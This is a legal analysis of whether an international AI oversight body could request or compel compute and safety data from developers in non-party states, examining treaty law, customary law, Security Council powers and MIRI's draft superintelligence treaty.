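# Can an international body request information from non-signatory AI developers under customary law?

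## What an international AI body would ask for, and from whom

Some proposals for governing advanced artificial intelligence (AI) rely on an international body that states would create by treaty to collect information about the most powerful systems. It would ask for compute data, meaning facts about AI chips and their use, such as how many a company has, where they are, who owns them and how much calculation a training run takes. It would also ask for safety data, meaning information about a model's dangerous capabilities, the tests its developer has run, its safeguards and any incidents. No such body exists yet. If states create one, some will probably stay out, and the developer whose information the body most needs may well be in one of those states.

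A treaty binds only the states that join it. Customary international law, the unwritten part of the law between states, does not depend on signatures, so it might offer a way to reach those outside the treaty. That depends on whether the body wants only permission to ask a question, a right to a reply, or a means of forcing one.

### Treaties, and why companies do not sign them

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), itself a treaty, sets out the rules about treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, "whatever its particular designation", so a document titled "agreement" or "accord" can also be a treaty. A state becomes a party once it has consented to be bound and the treaty is in force for it. Any other state is a non-party, which the convention calls a "third State". Under Article 26, a treaty in force binds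 its parties, and they must perform it in good faith.

Signing a treaty does not always make a state a party to it. States can agree that signature alone will express their consent, but many treaties also require ratification, a second formal act that usually follows domestic approval. Until a state ratifies such a treaty, its signature only authenticates the text and shows that it is willing to continue the treaty-making process, as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the nuclear inspectorate, explains in its *Glossary of Select Depositary Terms*. However, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose until it makes clear that it will not join.

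Companies do not join treaties. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties covers agreements between states and recognises that every state can conclude them. It does not rule out agreements with "other subjects of international law", but in practice these are mostly international organisations, and on the usual view an ordinary company does not qualify. A company can sign a voluntary code of conduct or a contract with a government, but neither makes it a party to a treaty.

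A treaty can reach a company through its state. The state promises other states that nobody under its jurisdiction will do a certain thing, then passes whatever law it needs to keep that promise. If the company disobeys, it breaks national law. If the state never passed the law, the state is in breach of the treaty, and Article 27 stops it from using its own law as an excuse. All of this depends on the state's consent, which is missing when a developer is in a state that isn't a party to the treaty.

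### Custom

Customary international law has no text to sign. In its *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries*, the International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, describes it as "unwritten law deriving from practice accepted as law". The conclusions are annexed to the UN General Assembly resolution *Identification of customary international law* (2018), which takes note of them and encourages states to circulate them. They are not binding in their own right, but the Commission claims that they follow the approach states and international courts already take.

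Anyone who asserts a customary rule must prove separately that a general practice exists and that states follow it out of a sense of legal right or obligation, which lawyers call *opinio juris*. The practice must be widespread, representative and consistent, but it need not be old. Suppose that twenty governments exchange the results of AI safety tests because each finds the others' results useful. This is a practice, but it is evidence of custom only if the governments exchange results because they believe that the law requires it. Governments that do so merely for convenience tend not to claim that they have a legal duty.

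Under the conclusions, only the practice of states, and in certain cases that of international organisations, counts towards a customary rule. This also matters for AI because much of the visible conduct is by companies. If every large developer published its safety tests before every release, that habit would not by itself create a customary rule, however regular it became. It could still help in assessing what states do, for instance if governments started to demand the reports. A resolution of the UN or of a conference cannot create custom by itself either, although it may be evidence of what states accept.

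Custom binds even states that had no part in making it, except persistent objectors. A state is exempt from a rule if it objected while the rule was forming and made its objection clear and known to other states, but only for as long as it keeps objecting. A government that opposes an emerging disclosure rule can avoid being bound by objecting in this way.

### Who is a "non-signatory developer"?

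The phrase is loose, since developers do not sign treaties at all, and it can describe three quite different situations.

In the simplest case, the developer's home state has never signed the treaty that created the body and has made no commitment to it. The home state is the one with jurisdiction over the developer because the company is incorporated or operates there. The discussion below mainly concerns this case, and "non-signatory developer" means a developer in this position unless otherwise noted.

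The developer's home state may instead have signed the treaty but not ratified it. A signatory that still has to ratify is not a party, so its position on handing over data is much the same as a non-signatory's. It does have an interim duty not to defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but it would take some argument to show that leaving one letter unanswered breaches that duty.

In the remaining case, a newspaper might also call the company a "non-signatory" because it has declined to join a voluntary code, even though its home state is a full party to the treaty. The gap here is much smaller than it sounds. The state owes the body whatever the treaty requires, and it can use domestic law to make the company report even if the company never joined the code. If the data do not arrive, the body can complain about the state.

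### What the body would want to know

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit which holds that superhuman AI built with present methods would most likely end in catastrophe, has proposed figures for all this. The first version of its proposal is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, a companion to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its drafters admit that they are not well versed in international law and call their figures guesses. Beyond oversight, they want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, AI far better than humans at every cognitive task. A body with a milder purpose would presumably ask for less, but the draft shows in unusual detail what a serious demand for data looks like.

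The main unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one step of arithmetic. The size of a training run is the total number of FLOPs it uses. Chips are counted in H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia AI chip.

| Activity in a party's jurisdiction | Rule | What the body receives |
|---|---|---|
| Training run below 10^22 FLOP | Free | Nothing |
| Training run from 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Report before the start; the body may refuse | Training code, estimated total FLOP, supervised access to the data; on request, saved copies of the model |
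| Training run above 10^24 FLOP, or further training of an existing model above 10^23 | Ban | A report from any party that discovers one |
| Chip cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared facilities | A register of location, type, quantity, identifiers and connections, within 120 days and then at least every 90 |
| Transfer of AI chips | At least 14 days' notice | Notice of the transfer and a chance to observe it |

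The chip register and the training reports check each other. Roughly,

total FLOP = number of chips × rated speed per chip × share of that speed achieved × time.

The If Anyone Builds It draft rates an H100 at 990 trillion operations per second, so sixteen of them can perform about 1.6 × 10^16 per second. At full speed, they would need a little over seven days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about two years to reach 10^24. A cluster just small enough to avoid registration could therefore enter the reporting band in about a week, but it would be impractical for a banned run. An outsider who knows how many chips a developer has, and how long it can use them, can use the same calculation to estimate the maximum size of its training run without seeing its code.

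The thresholds are low by current standards. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026), which sets out MIRI's later version, puts the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B at about 5 × 10^24. The ban would cover both. MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 adds that some thirty models had probably passed 10^25 by 2025. If the body wrote to a frontier developer in a non-party, it would therefore be asking about a training run that no developer inside the treaty may carry out without a special exemption.

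The drafts cover safety data in less detail. They do not list a developer's own dangerous-capability tests among the items parties must submit, although the body may request any further documentation on a run it supervises. In the later version, as MIRI summarises it, the body tests new models itself and keeps the details secret by default. This requires access to the models, which a non-party has not agreed to give.

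### The clause about non-parties

Both versions briefly mention non-members. In the If Anyone Builds It draft, the mention is in *Article X*, in the rules on challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a suspected site. A party may request an inspection, or the body's own analysts may find something suspicious. The Executive Council, a committee of member states, then reviews the information it has "in order to request additional information, of Parties or non-Parties", to propose an inspection, or to drop the matter.

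MIRI has since changed much of the institutional structure around that clause but kept its wording. The first version has an International Superintelligence Agency, with a council of fifteen states that decides most things by majority. The full text, published in November 2025, drops the agency and gives the technical work to a smaller Coalition Technical Body. Its council initially consists of the United States and China, acting by consensus. The 2026 conference paper refers readers to the full text for the articles. The *Summary* of May 2026 does not mention the clause, but it is explicitly an abridgement and gives no sign that MIRI has dropped the idea.

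The change of council matters more to a non-party than the change of name. Under the earlier draft, a request to a non-party would need a majority of the fifteen council members. Under the later one, the United States and China would both have to agree to it, and both would receive everything the body received in reply. A government that distrusts either country might be more willing to answer the fifteen-member agency.

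It is unclear whom the clause means by "non-Parties". The parties are states, so the term most naturally means states that have not joined. The draft's article on chip sales supports this reading, because to cover companies as well, the drafters added "or entities outside a Party State" after non-party states. But the article on protective measures applies to a "State or other actor (whether a Party or a non-Party)", which treats a company as a possible non-party. The drafters disclaim expertise in international law and may not have chosen either wording with this distinction in mind. A negotiated text would have to settle the point.

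The clause also sets no deadline and states no duty to reply. The If Anyone Builds It draft is much stricter between parties. A party that receives a complaint about its compliance must acknowledge it within 36 hours and clarify within five days. For non-parties, the draft provides only for a "request", and the legal effect of a request on a state outside the treaty depends on the law on non-parties. The draft does not seem to rely heavily on these requests. Most of the body's information about non-parties would come from whistleblowers and from members' intelligence services, which the draft encourages but does not oblige to collect it.

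### What exists in 2026

The existing bodies closest to this role have no power to demand data. The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed its forty members in February 2026. The panel assesses and reports on existing research without prescribing policy, and it cannot require developers to publish anything.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, collects information directly from AI companies. Since February 2025, it has run a voluntary reporting framework in which developers answer a common questionnaire about how they manage risk. The questionnaire is based on a code of conduct from the G7 group of large economies, and the OECD publishes the answers.

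### Developer D

This report will test each legal route on a hypothetical case. Developer D is an AI company that is incorporated and operates in State N, which has never signed the treaty that set up the body. State M is a party to the treaty. D is planning a very large training run, and nothing has gone wrong so far. The body and M want to know the number of chips D will use, the planned FLOP, and the results of D's tests for dangerous capabilities.

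Some of these are easier to get than others. People outside D may know the chip count, because AI chips pass through very few parties before reaching a buyer. The planned FLOP is an internal figure at D, though the chip count would put an upper limit on it. The test results are the hardest to get, because the new model does not exist yet. For now, the body can ask about D's earlier models and the tests D plans to run, but it would have to request the new model's results later.

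Whether the body may ask for information depends on the powers its members gave it, and on whether writing to the non-signatory state (N), or directly to the developer (D) without going through N, infringes any of N's rights. Permission to ask would not by itself oblige N or D to answer, just as a company is free to refuse a journalist's questions.

Whether anyone must answer is a separate question, which depends on whether a rule binds the recipient of the request. N has accepted no treaty duty to the body, so the rule would have to come from custom, another commitment N has made, or a national law that applies to D. The duty might bind N but not D, and N might owe it only to M, as one state to another, and not to the body.

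Compulsion is what M or the body can do if it gets no answer. A duty to answer does not guarantee a remedy, since N could owe M an explanation that no court has jurisdiction to order. M may also be able to get information that D has no legal duty to give. If D needs chips that M controls, M may be able to make their sale conditional on D disclosing the chip count and the test results, and D may comply even though no rule of international law requires it to.

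## What a treaty can require of states that have not joined it

If State N has a duty to answer, some rule must have created it. The body's founding treaty cannot do so alone, because under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without that state's consent. If the treaty ordered every state in the world to report its large training runs, the order would bind State M and the other parties, but not N.

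The rule comes from Roman law and now rests on the equality of states. Schweisfurth (1985) points out in *International Treaties and Third States* that if a few governments could make law for outsiders by signing a treaty among themselves, the outsiders would no longer be their equals.

A treaty can harm a state without binding it. Schweisfurth gives the example of the International Coffee Agreement of 1983, which required members to limit coffee imports from non-members whenever export quotas were in effect. A non-member might sell less coffee as a result, but it had no duty to export less. Article I of the draft by Scher and colleagues would affect non-parties similarly by denying them access to AI chips that could contribute to superintelligence if unsupervised. Losing that access could seriously harm N, but it wouldn't oblige N to report anything.

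Schweisfurth argues that a treaty does not bind outsiders just because it needs every state's compliance to work. The danger of a holdout is a good reason to want that state in the treaty, but it doesn't explain how the state came to be bound. Some Soviet lawyers disagreed, and thought the Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968 bound outsiders because a single holdout could defeat the purpose. A similar argument could be made for a treaty halting dangerous AI development, since Scher and colleagues maintain that a halt only works if it extends to all countries. Schweisfurth takes the same view of treaties that set up a lasting regime for a canal or a demilitarised territory. Outsiders have to respect such a regime only if custom requires it or they have accepted it themselves.

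### Accepting a duty from outside

A non-party can take on a single treaty duty without joining the treaty. Under Article 35, the parties must intend the provision to create an obligation for the non-party, and the non-party must expressly accept that obligation in writing, so a speech welcoming the treaty would not be enough. Schweisfurth calls the result a "collateral agreement" between the non-party and the parties, and this agreement is what binds the non-party. Suppose the AI treaty invited non-parties to report training runs above 10^22 FLOP, and N's foreign minister wrote back accepting that clause. N would owe the reports, but it would not have accepted the inspections or the ban on larger runs.

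Once N has accepted the duty, Article 37 allows it to be revoked or modified only with the consent of both N and the parties, unless they have agreed otherwise. N could not cancel the duty alone, nor could the parties make it stricter without N's consent. This could be a problem for an AI treaty, which needs to keep up with the technology. In the Scher draft, the head of the technical body can change a FLOP threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk, and the change lasts thirty days without the council's approval. The council can also amend the whole agreement by consensus. If N had accepted a duty tied to 10^22 FLOP, that figure would continue to apply to N unless its letter of acceptance also covered later changes.

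A treaty can give a non-party rights more easily than obligations. Under Article 36, the parties can offer a non-party a right, and the law presumes its assent unless there is some sign to the contrary or the treaty provides otherwise. But a state that uses the right must meet its conditions, which could include disclosure. For example, the treaty might let non-parties buy chips if they report how their developers use them (a trade measure of the kind discussed later). N could decline the offer and owe nothing. If N accepted, Article 37 would protect its right from later changes only if the parties had intended that it could not be changed or revoked without N's consent.

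The parties must also have intended to give outsiders a right, and general wording may not show that intent. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea of 1982 often refers to "all States", and the lawyer Luke Lee argued that some non-parties could therefore claim its benefits. Schweisfurth finds this contrived. He reads the phrase as meaning all the states that join, in contrast with smaller groups in the same text, such as coastal or landlocked states. He adds that the convention was a package deal, and an outsider that took only the benefits would undo it. An AI treaty meant to offer non-parties something should therefore name them.

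Article 38 leaves open the possibility that a treaty rule could bind N by becoming customary law. The duty would then come from custom, and whether such a custom exists for AI information is a separate question. Lawyers have disagreed about whether N itself must recognise the rule. The article refers to a customary rule "recognized as such", and Schweisfurth thinks each outsider must have recognised the rule individually, since otherwise states could get around Article 34 by calling a treaty rule custom. The International Law Commission's 2018 conclusions do not require this. On their view, now the usual one, the rule would bind N unless N were a persistent objector, so staying silent is riskier for N than on Schweisfurth's reading.

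Article 18's interim duty not to defeat a signed treaty's object and purpose doesn't apply to N, because N has never signed. If N signed subject to ratification, a rough test of any later act would be whether N could still carry out the treaty afterwards. N could withhold D's chip count for a year and still report the chips once it ratified. N would find it harder to defend letting D split its chips among hundreds of small, unrecorded sites just before the register was due. N could end the duty by announcing that it will not join, as the United States did in 2002 with the statute of the International Criminal Court, which it had signed in 2000.

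### Agreements with the body itself

The Vienna Convention applies to the body's founding treaty because that treaty is between states, and Article 5 confirms that the convention covers treaties that create an organisation. The convention would not cover a written agreement between the body and N, although Article 3 preserves whatever legal force such an agreement has.

A second Vienna Convention, adopted in 1986, deals with treaties to which international organisations are parties. It applies the rule of consent to organisations as well as states, so an organisation outside a treaty isn't bound by it either. An organisation's own rules determine how it may accept an obligation under a treaty it hasn't joined. Nearly four decades later, the 1986 convention still lacked the thirty-five state ratifications it needs to enter into force, though many of its rules match 1969 rules that lawyers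 already treat as custom.

If its members have given it the power to make agreements, the body can negotiate one with N for specific data, such as a yearly chip count. N would then be obliged to provide the data because it had agreed to. The 1986 convention does not help the body with a state that refuses to negotiate.

### Why one answer does not commit N to another

Suppose N answers the body's first letter by sending D's chip count. A year later, M claims that N has accepted the reporting system by taking part in it. The leading case on such claims is the International Court of Justice's *North Sea Continental Shelf Cases* (1969), in which Denmark and the Netherlands were in dispute with West Germany over the seabed.

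Denmark and the Netherlands wanted to divide the North Sea seabed by equidistance, a method from Article 6 of the 1958 Geneva Convention on the Continental Shelf that gives each state the areas closest to its own coast. Germany's North Sea coast curves inwards, so the two boundary lines would have met fairly close to shore and left Germany with a small triangle. Germany had signed the convention but not ratified it, and denied that the method bound non-parties.

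One argument against Germany was that it had accepted the convention's rules through its conduct and public statements. The Court rejected this, holding that only a very definite and very consistent course of conduct could have that effect. It also asked why Germany had not simply ratified the convention if it had meant to accept the rules. When a treaty provides a formal way to join, a court should be slow to assume that a state that hasn't used it has become bound in some other way.

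The Court left some room for estoppel, a doctrine that stops a state from reversing a position when others have relied on it and would be harmed by the change. Germany would have had to accept the rules clearly and consistently, and Denmark or the Netherlands would have had to change their position because of that acceptance and suffer some harm. The Court found no evidence of this.

M's case against N would be weaker than the one Germany defeated. Germany had signed the convention without a reservation to Article 6, had once announced that it would ratify, and had apparently relied on parts of the convention in its own public claims. N has only answered a letter. M would have a serious argument only if N had done something like send a chip register every 90 days for several years and assure other governments that it would continue, and M had shut down its own monitoring as a result. Even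 then, the argument would cover only what N had led M to expect, which would not include the results of D's safety tests if N had never sent any.

N can also protect itself with little effort. In March 1966, Denmark and the Netherlands agreed on their boundary in the disputed part of the North Sea. Less than two months later, according to the International Court of Justice's judgment, Germany sent both governments a note denying that their agreement could affect its own boundaries. N could likewise state, whenever it sends data, that it does so voluntarily and accepts no obligation to continue.

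The Vienna Convention, adopted three months after the judgment, is stricter still, since Article 35 requires a non-party state to accept an obligation in writing. The Court's approach remains relevant because some important states, including the United States, India and France, have not joined the Convention. The basic rule of consent binds them as custom, but it is less clear that the writing requirement does, so a dispute with one of them might well depend on that state's conduct.

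### How the draft's clauses fare

MIRI's clause on non-parties lets the Executive Council request information from a state that has not joined the treaty, but the state is free to ignore the request. It would have to answer only if it had accepted a duty to do so, and the clause contains no such duty.

The Single Convention on Narcotic Drugs of 1961 provides an older model for such a clause. Its supervisory board has to ask governments outside the convention for estimates, just as it collects them from the parties. If the board has objective reasons to believe that a country is seriously endangering the convention's aims, it can ask the government for an explanation or propose consultations, and it can then call for remedial measures. If the government doesn't respond satisfactorily, the board can bring the matter to the attention of the parties and the UN organs that deal with drugs. Schweisfurth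 concludes that the parties wanted the convention to be effective against non-members too, but refrained from imposing any obligations on them. They gave the board enough power to put some pressure on a government.

An AI treaty could copy this sequence. N would have no legal duty to answer at any stage, but it would know that silence might lead to public discussion of its AI industry. MIRI's clause on non-parties is limited to the initial request, and the only next step in the same provision is an inspection.

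The clause on inspections is worded much more strongly. Once the council calls for a challenge inspection, "the nation in which the site is present" must grant access within 24 hours. The rest of the article suggests that this means only parties, though the phrase alone could include N. In the Scher draft, the inspectors need the approval of "the Party being inspected", and the limit of twenty inspections a year applies to each party's territory. The procedure is also modelled on the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which a party can request an inspection only on another party's territory or in a place under that party's control.

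Even the wider reading would not help the body. If the drafters did mean to include N, that meets only the first condition in Article 35, and N has still not accepted the obligation in writing. A council vote to approve the inspection cannot replace N's consent, whether the vote is by majority, as in the If Anyone Builds It version, or by consensus. For the same reason, officials from a party would need N's permission to search people and vehicles leaving a site on N's territory during the 24 hours, even though the treaty provides for such searches.

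Article XII goes further and covers what the draft calls "Protective Actions", which include sabotage and, as a last resort, military strikes on AI facilities in states that have not joined. The parties promise not to treat such an action as aggression if it meets the article's requirements. M, as a party, can make that promise about its own response, but it cannot give up the right of N, a non-party, to object. Whether an attack on N is lawful depends on the UN Charter's rules on force, including the right of self-defence that the draft invokes.

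The draft also provides that a state which withdraws remains subject to these actions. The state is still a party during its twelve-month notice period, so the draft can require it to remove or disable its large chip clusters. After that, it is in the same position as N. As a precedent for continued pressure, Scher and colleagues cite Resolution 1718, by which the UN Security Council imposed sanctions on North Korea after its 2006 nuclear test, even though North Korea had announced its withdrawal from the NPT. However, the resolution bound North Korea because it was a UN member, regardless of the treaty it had left. The precedent therefore supports going to the Security Council, but does little to show that an AI treaty can by itself bind a former member.

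### Taiwan as a test of consent

Taiwan produces most of the world's AI chips, mainly through TSMC, and most states do not recognise it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest that it could commit itself to the AI agreement without becoming a party. They point to the NPT as an example. Taiwan has repeatedly declared that it considers itself bound by that treaty's principles, and it lets the IAEA inspect its nuclear facilities under an agreement with the United States and the agency.

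Taiwan is a less close precedent than the draft suggests. Scher and colleagues describe it as adhering to the NPT without having signed it, but the government in Taipei signed the treaty in 1968 and ratified it in 1970, while it still held China's seat at the UN. It lost the seat in October 1971, and the three-way agreement dates from that December. Taiwan therefore continued a commitment it had already made, whereas its commitment under an AI agreement would be new.

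The proposal combines two ways for Taiwan to consent, a declaration and a written agreement with the body, and the agreement would be more useful. A declaration that Taiwan is "bound by the principles" of an AI agreement would be too vague to show that it must submit a chip register every 90 days. The International Court of Justice accepted in the *Nuclear Tests* cases of 1974 that a public declaration can bind a state that clearly intends to be bound, but the declaration would have to identify the duty. A written agreement could specify the data, the deadlines and the sites open to inspectors. It would also avoid some of the argument about whether Taiwan is a "third State" under Article 35, because the agreement could itself create Taiwan's obligations.

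Taiwan might prefer, for political reasons, to report to Washington alone. In the Scher draft, China, which claims Taiwan as part of its territory, sits on the council and sees everything the technical body receives, which would include a detailed account of Taiwan's most valuable industry.

N could use the same approach with fewer complications, since nobody disputes that it is a state. It could accept a reporting duty for D's largest training runs and reject the rest of the treaty. That might suit a government that wants to reassure its neighbours but objects to the ban. The body would still have to persuade N to agree.

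### The Security Council

The main way to impose a duty on N against its will is through the UN Charter. Under Article 25, UN members agree to carry out the decisions of the Security Council, the organ responsible for international peace and security. The UN has 193 members, so N is almost certainly one of them. If the Council decided that N must report D's chip count to the body, N would have to do so even though it had never joined the AI treaty. Under Article 103 of the Charter, that duty would prevail over any conflicting treaty obligation.

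Strictly speaking, N consented to this when it joined the UN and accepted the Council's powers, though lawyers often treat it as an exception to the rule of consent. Schweisfurth mentions a similar argument from consent about measures against aggressor states. But N's consent was general, given perhaps decades before anyone trained a large AI model, and N cannot withdraw it when the Council makes a decision N dislikes.

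Not every Security Council resolution creates a duty. The Council usually signals a binding decision with the word "decides", while "calls upon" tends to introduce a recommendation. Before using its strongest powers, under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, it must determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It has wide discretion over what counts as a threat, but some members would probably say that it was acting too early, because D has only planned a training run and nothing has gone wrong.

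In Resolution 1540 (2004), the Security Council imposed obligations on all states without responding to a specific incident. The resolution declared the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons a threat to international peace. It required states to adopt and enforce laws that bar non-state actors, such as terrorist groups, from acquiring these weapons, and to control related materials. It applied even to India, Israel and Pakistan, which had never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Some governments objected that the Council's fifteen members were legislating for everyone else.

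A similar resolution on AI could require every UN member to make its developers report large training runs to the body. N would have to pass a law requiring this, and D would then have to comply with it. In Resolution 1540, however, the Council *decided* that states must pass the laws but only *called upon* them to report their progress to a committee. A resolution meant to get data from N would have to use *decides* for the duty to supply the data as well.

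In Resolution 1718, the UN Security Council decided that North Korea must give the IAEA access to people, documents, equipment and facilities, beyond what its earlier safeguards agreement required. This is close to what an international AI body would want from a state that has not joined its treaty, and it shows that the Council can order a state to disclose information to another organisation. North Korea had a legal duty to comply but did not, and the Council's sanctions failed to get the inspectors the access the Council had ordered.

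For AI, the veto is the bigger obstacle. A substantive decision needs nine votes, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it, including a Chapter VII measure directed at itself. If N were the United States or China, where most of the leading developers are, the Council could not impose a reporting duty on it unless that country chose not to use its veto. If both countries had joined the AI treaty, as MIRI's draft envisages, the Council would be more useful, because they could support a resolution against a smaller state. Russia, France or the United Kingdom might still veto it to protect an ally or their own companies. The Council is therefore most likely to help with a state that has few powerful allies, and such a state may not have a developer like D.

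Scholars disagree about whether Article 2(6) of the Charter is a further exception. It requires the UN to ensure that non-members act in accordance with the Charter's principles, as far as this is necessary for international peace and security. The jurist Hans Kelsen thought that the Charter claimed authority over states that had never joined it. Schweisfurth reads the clause as imposing an obligation only on the UN, which fits the wording better because the UN must "ensure" the result.

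This question has very little practical effect today because almost every state is a member of the UN. Taiwan is the non-member that could matter for AI, but China would insist that Taiwan is already covered as part of China, and could veto any Security Council resolution that implied otherwise. Even on Kelsen's reading, a non-member would only have to follow the principles in Article 2, such as settling disputes peacefully and refraining from force. None of them requires a government to give an international body information such as how many chips a company owns.

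## Whether custom already contains a duty to share AI information

The customary rule that would help the body most would require a state to give an international body, on request, compute and safety data about developers under its jurisdiction. If custom contained this rule, State N would have to give the body Developer D's chip count on request, even though State N never joined the treaty.

The rule would require a state to give compute and safety data to an international body on request, and each part of it needs its own support. The *Draft conclusions on identification of customary international law, with commentaries* call for comparable conduct, and cite the 1927 *Lotus* judgment, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice looked for closely analogous precedents. A law that makes a company report to its own government is not a close precedent for a state's duty to report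 to an outside body.

### What counts as evidence

A long record of cooperation may be weak evidence of a legal duty to cooperate. In the *Right of Passage* case (International Court of Justice, 1960), Portugal had repeatedly moved troops and armed police across Indian territory to reach its enclaves, with permission each time. Portugal pointed out that the authorities had always agreed. The Court found nothing to show that Britain or India had been obliged to agree, so Portugal had no right of passage for those forces. Similarly, a non-signatory's long record of answering requests for AI information would be weak evidence of a duty unless it had treated answering as a duty.

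Other states must also know about a practice before it can count towards custom. If two governments' AI institutes exchange test results in confidence, the exchange does not count until other states learn of it.

An international organisation's own practice can count towards customary rules within its mandate, and it carries more weight if many member states endorse it. The body could therefore help to create a rule by requesting information and claiming a right to receive it. States would still need to reply and to accept that they were obliged to do so.

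A treaty may record an existing custom, give definite shape to an emerging one, or lead states to follow its terms later as general law. But a party that reports because a treaty requires it is only complying with the treaty, so how non-parties behave, and how parties treat them, is more useful evidence of custom. Reports from M would therefore be weak evidence, while reports from N might be strong evidence, provided N did not describe them as voluntary.

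A resolution's weight as evidence of customary law depends on its wording, how states voted and how they explained their votes. A unanimous vote for a text that "encourages" disclosure is weak evidence that states consider disclosure compulsory.

A state's silence counts as evidence of acceptance only if the state knew of the practice, had time to respond, and had some reason to. N has little reason to comment when other countries send the body information about their own developers. It would have a reason if the body announced that every state owed it data and listed N as being in default. Under the conclusions, it would then be risky for N to stay silent for several years.

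### The evidence so far

| Evidence | State practice? | Done from a sense of customary duty? | Disclosure to an international body? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Assembly resolutions on AI | Yes, in how states vote and explain their votes | No | No duty to disclose |
| Summit declarations | Yes | No | No duty to disclose |
| Council of Europe convention | Yes | No, parties act under the treaty | Yes, but about governments' own measures |
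| National and state reporting laws | Yes | No, governments present them as domestic policy | No, companies report to regulators at home |
| Company commitments | No | No | Sometimes, and voluntarily |
| US–China incident channel | Yes | No sign of it | No, each government would tell the other |

In March 2024, the General Assembly adopted its first general resolution on AI, proposed by the United States, without a vote. The resolution had broad support, but it is not binding. It encourages states to promote safe AI and gives no international body a right to information about a developer.

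UN Secretary-General António Guterres used stronger language in September 2026, when he told the Assembly that the countries leading in AI must share information on emerging safety risks, according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). He also called for a multilateral framework to manage those risks. He was appealing for something new, and he speaks for the UN secretariat, so his "must" is not evidence of what any state accepts as law.

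In the Bletchley Declaration, made at a summit in November 2023, the European Union and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, encouraged developers to be transparent about how they measure and control dangerous capabilities. The governments did not promise to share data with each other. They also chose a political declaration over a treaty, which makes it harder to argue that they were recognising a legal duty.

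The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 states, opened its AI convention for signature in September 2024. The convention is the nearest thing to a duty to share AI information, because its parties must report to an international body, the Conference of the Parties. However, they report on what they have done to apply the convention, such as passing laws, and do not have to send a company's chip count or test results. They also need not apply the convention to activities that protect national security. A party that files its report is performing a treaty obligation.

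National laws come much closer to requiring the data that the body would want. In October 2023, President Biden ordered companies to report almost exactly that data to the US government: training runs above 10^26 FLOP, the results of their safety tests, and the location and total power of large computing clusters. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and no government appears to have protested that international law required the United States to keep it.

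California requires the largest developers to report critical safety incidents to its Office of Emergency Services, normally within fifteen days. China makes companies file details of certain public AI services with its internet regulator. The European Union can also demand information from developers that sell there, but that power is a matter of access to its market. These laws all count as state practice, although the practice of a province or a state within a federation generally carries less weight than that of the central government. Legislation is much better evidence of custom when its drafters explain that international law requires it. These lawmakers were protecting their own public and did not claim that international law required them to act.

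The laws still matter to the body in practice, because N cannot share information it has never collected. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports a similar view from the China specialist Paul Triolo. He thinks the United States and China would each need to make large AI companies report serious incidents domestically before either country could reliably notify the other.

Companies' promises and reports are easy to overrate as evidence of a customary duty, because they are voluntary and are not state practice. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety frameworks and to share more sensitive details with trusted actors, including their home governments. Some developers also answer the OECD's questionnaire, so an international organisation does receive safety information directly from companies. Governments could build on this by endorsing the reports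 as something their developers owe an international body. *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the Security Council in September 2026 for international mechanisms to report serious safety incidents. His request suggests that governments were not already required to make such reports.

The incident channel between the United States and China is the most interesting of the six because it involves the two governments whose conduct matters most. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the announcements each side made in late September. They match almost word for word, except that the White House uses President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", where Beijing writes "AI". Each announcement covers the channel in one sentence, which does not define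 an incident or list what one government must tell the other.

The channel was still under development by mid-November, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described the channel's purpose as prompt warning of serious incidents. He also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. The reported plans do not mention compute data. Exchanging best practices would bring the talks slightly closer to safety data, but a government can explain how it tests models without revealing how any particular model performed.

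If both governments sent warnings for years and came to regard doing so as obligatory, a customary rule could form between them alone. Lawyers call this "particular custom", and *Right of Passage* confirms that two states are enough to form it. The rule would give the body no rights, and it would bind N only if N were one of the two states.

### What Washington and Beijing say about international oversight

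The US government has repeatedly and publicly rejected international control of AI. In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a UN debate that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control of AI (Axios, 2025). At the AI summit in New Delhi the following February, he repeated a position that he said the administration had already stated many times: "We totally reject global governance of AI" (official text in Kratsios, 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*).

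President Trump took the same position before the General Assembly on 22 September 2026, dismissing international regulation as a "globalist scheme". The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that a "global regulator" would not secure a prosperous future, according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*. Prepared UN statements by a president and a senior adviser carry more weight than a casual remark by a junior official.

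American policy used to be different. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), notes that the Biden administration backed the Bletchley Declaration, the 2024 General Assembly resolution and the Council of Europe convention. Someone arguing for the candidate rule could cite these as earlier American support, but they show support for international institutions in general, and none of them recognizes a duty on states to disclose their developers' data on request.

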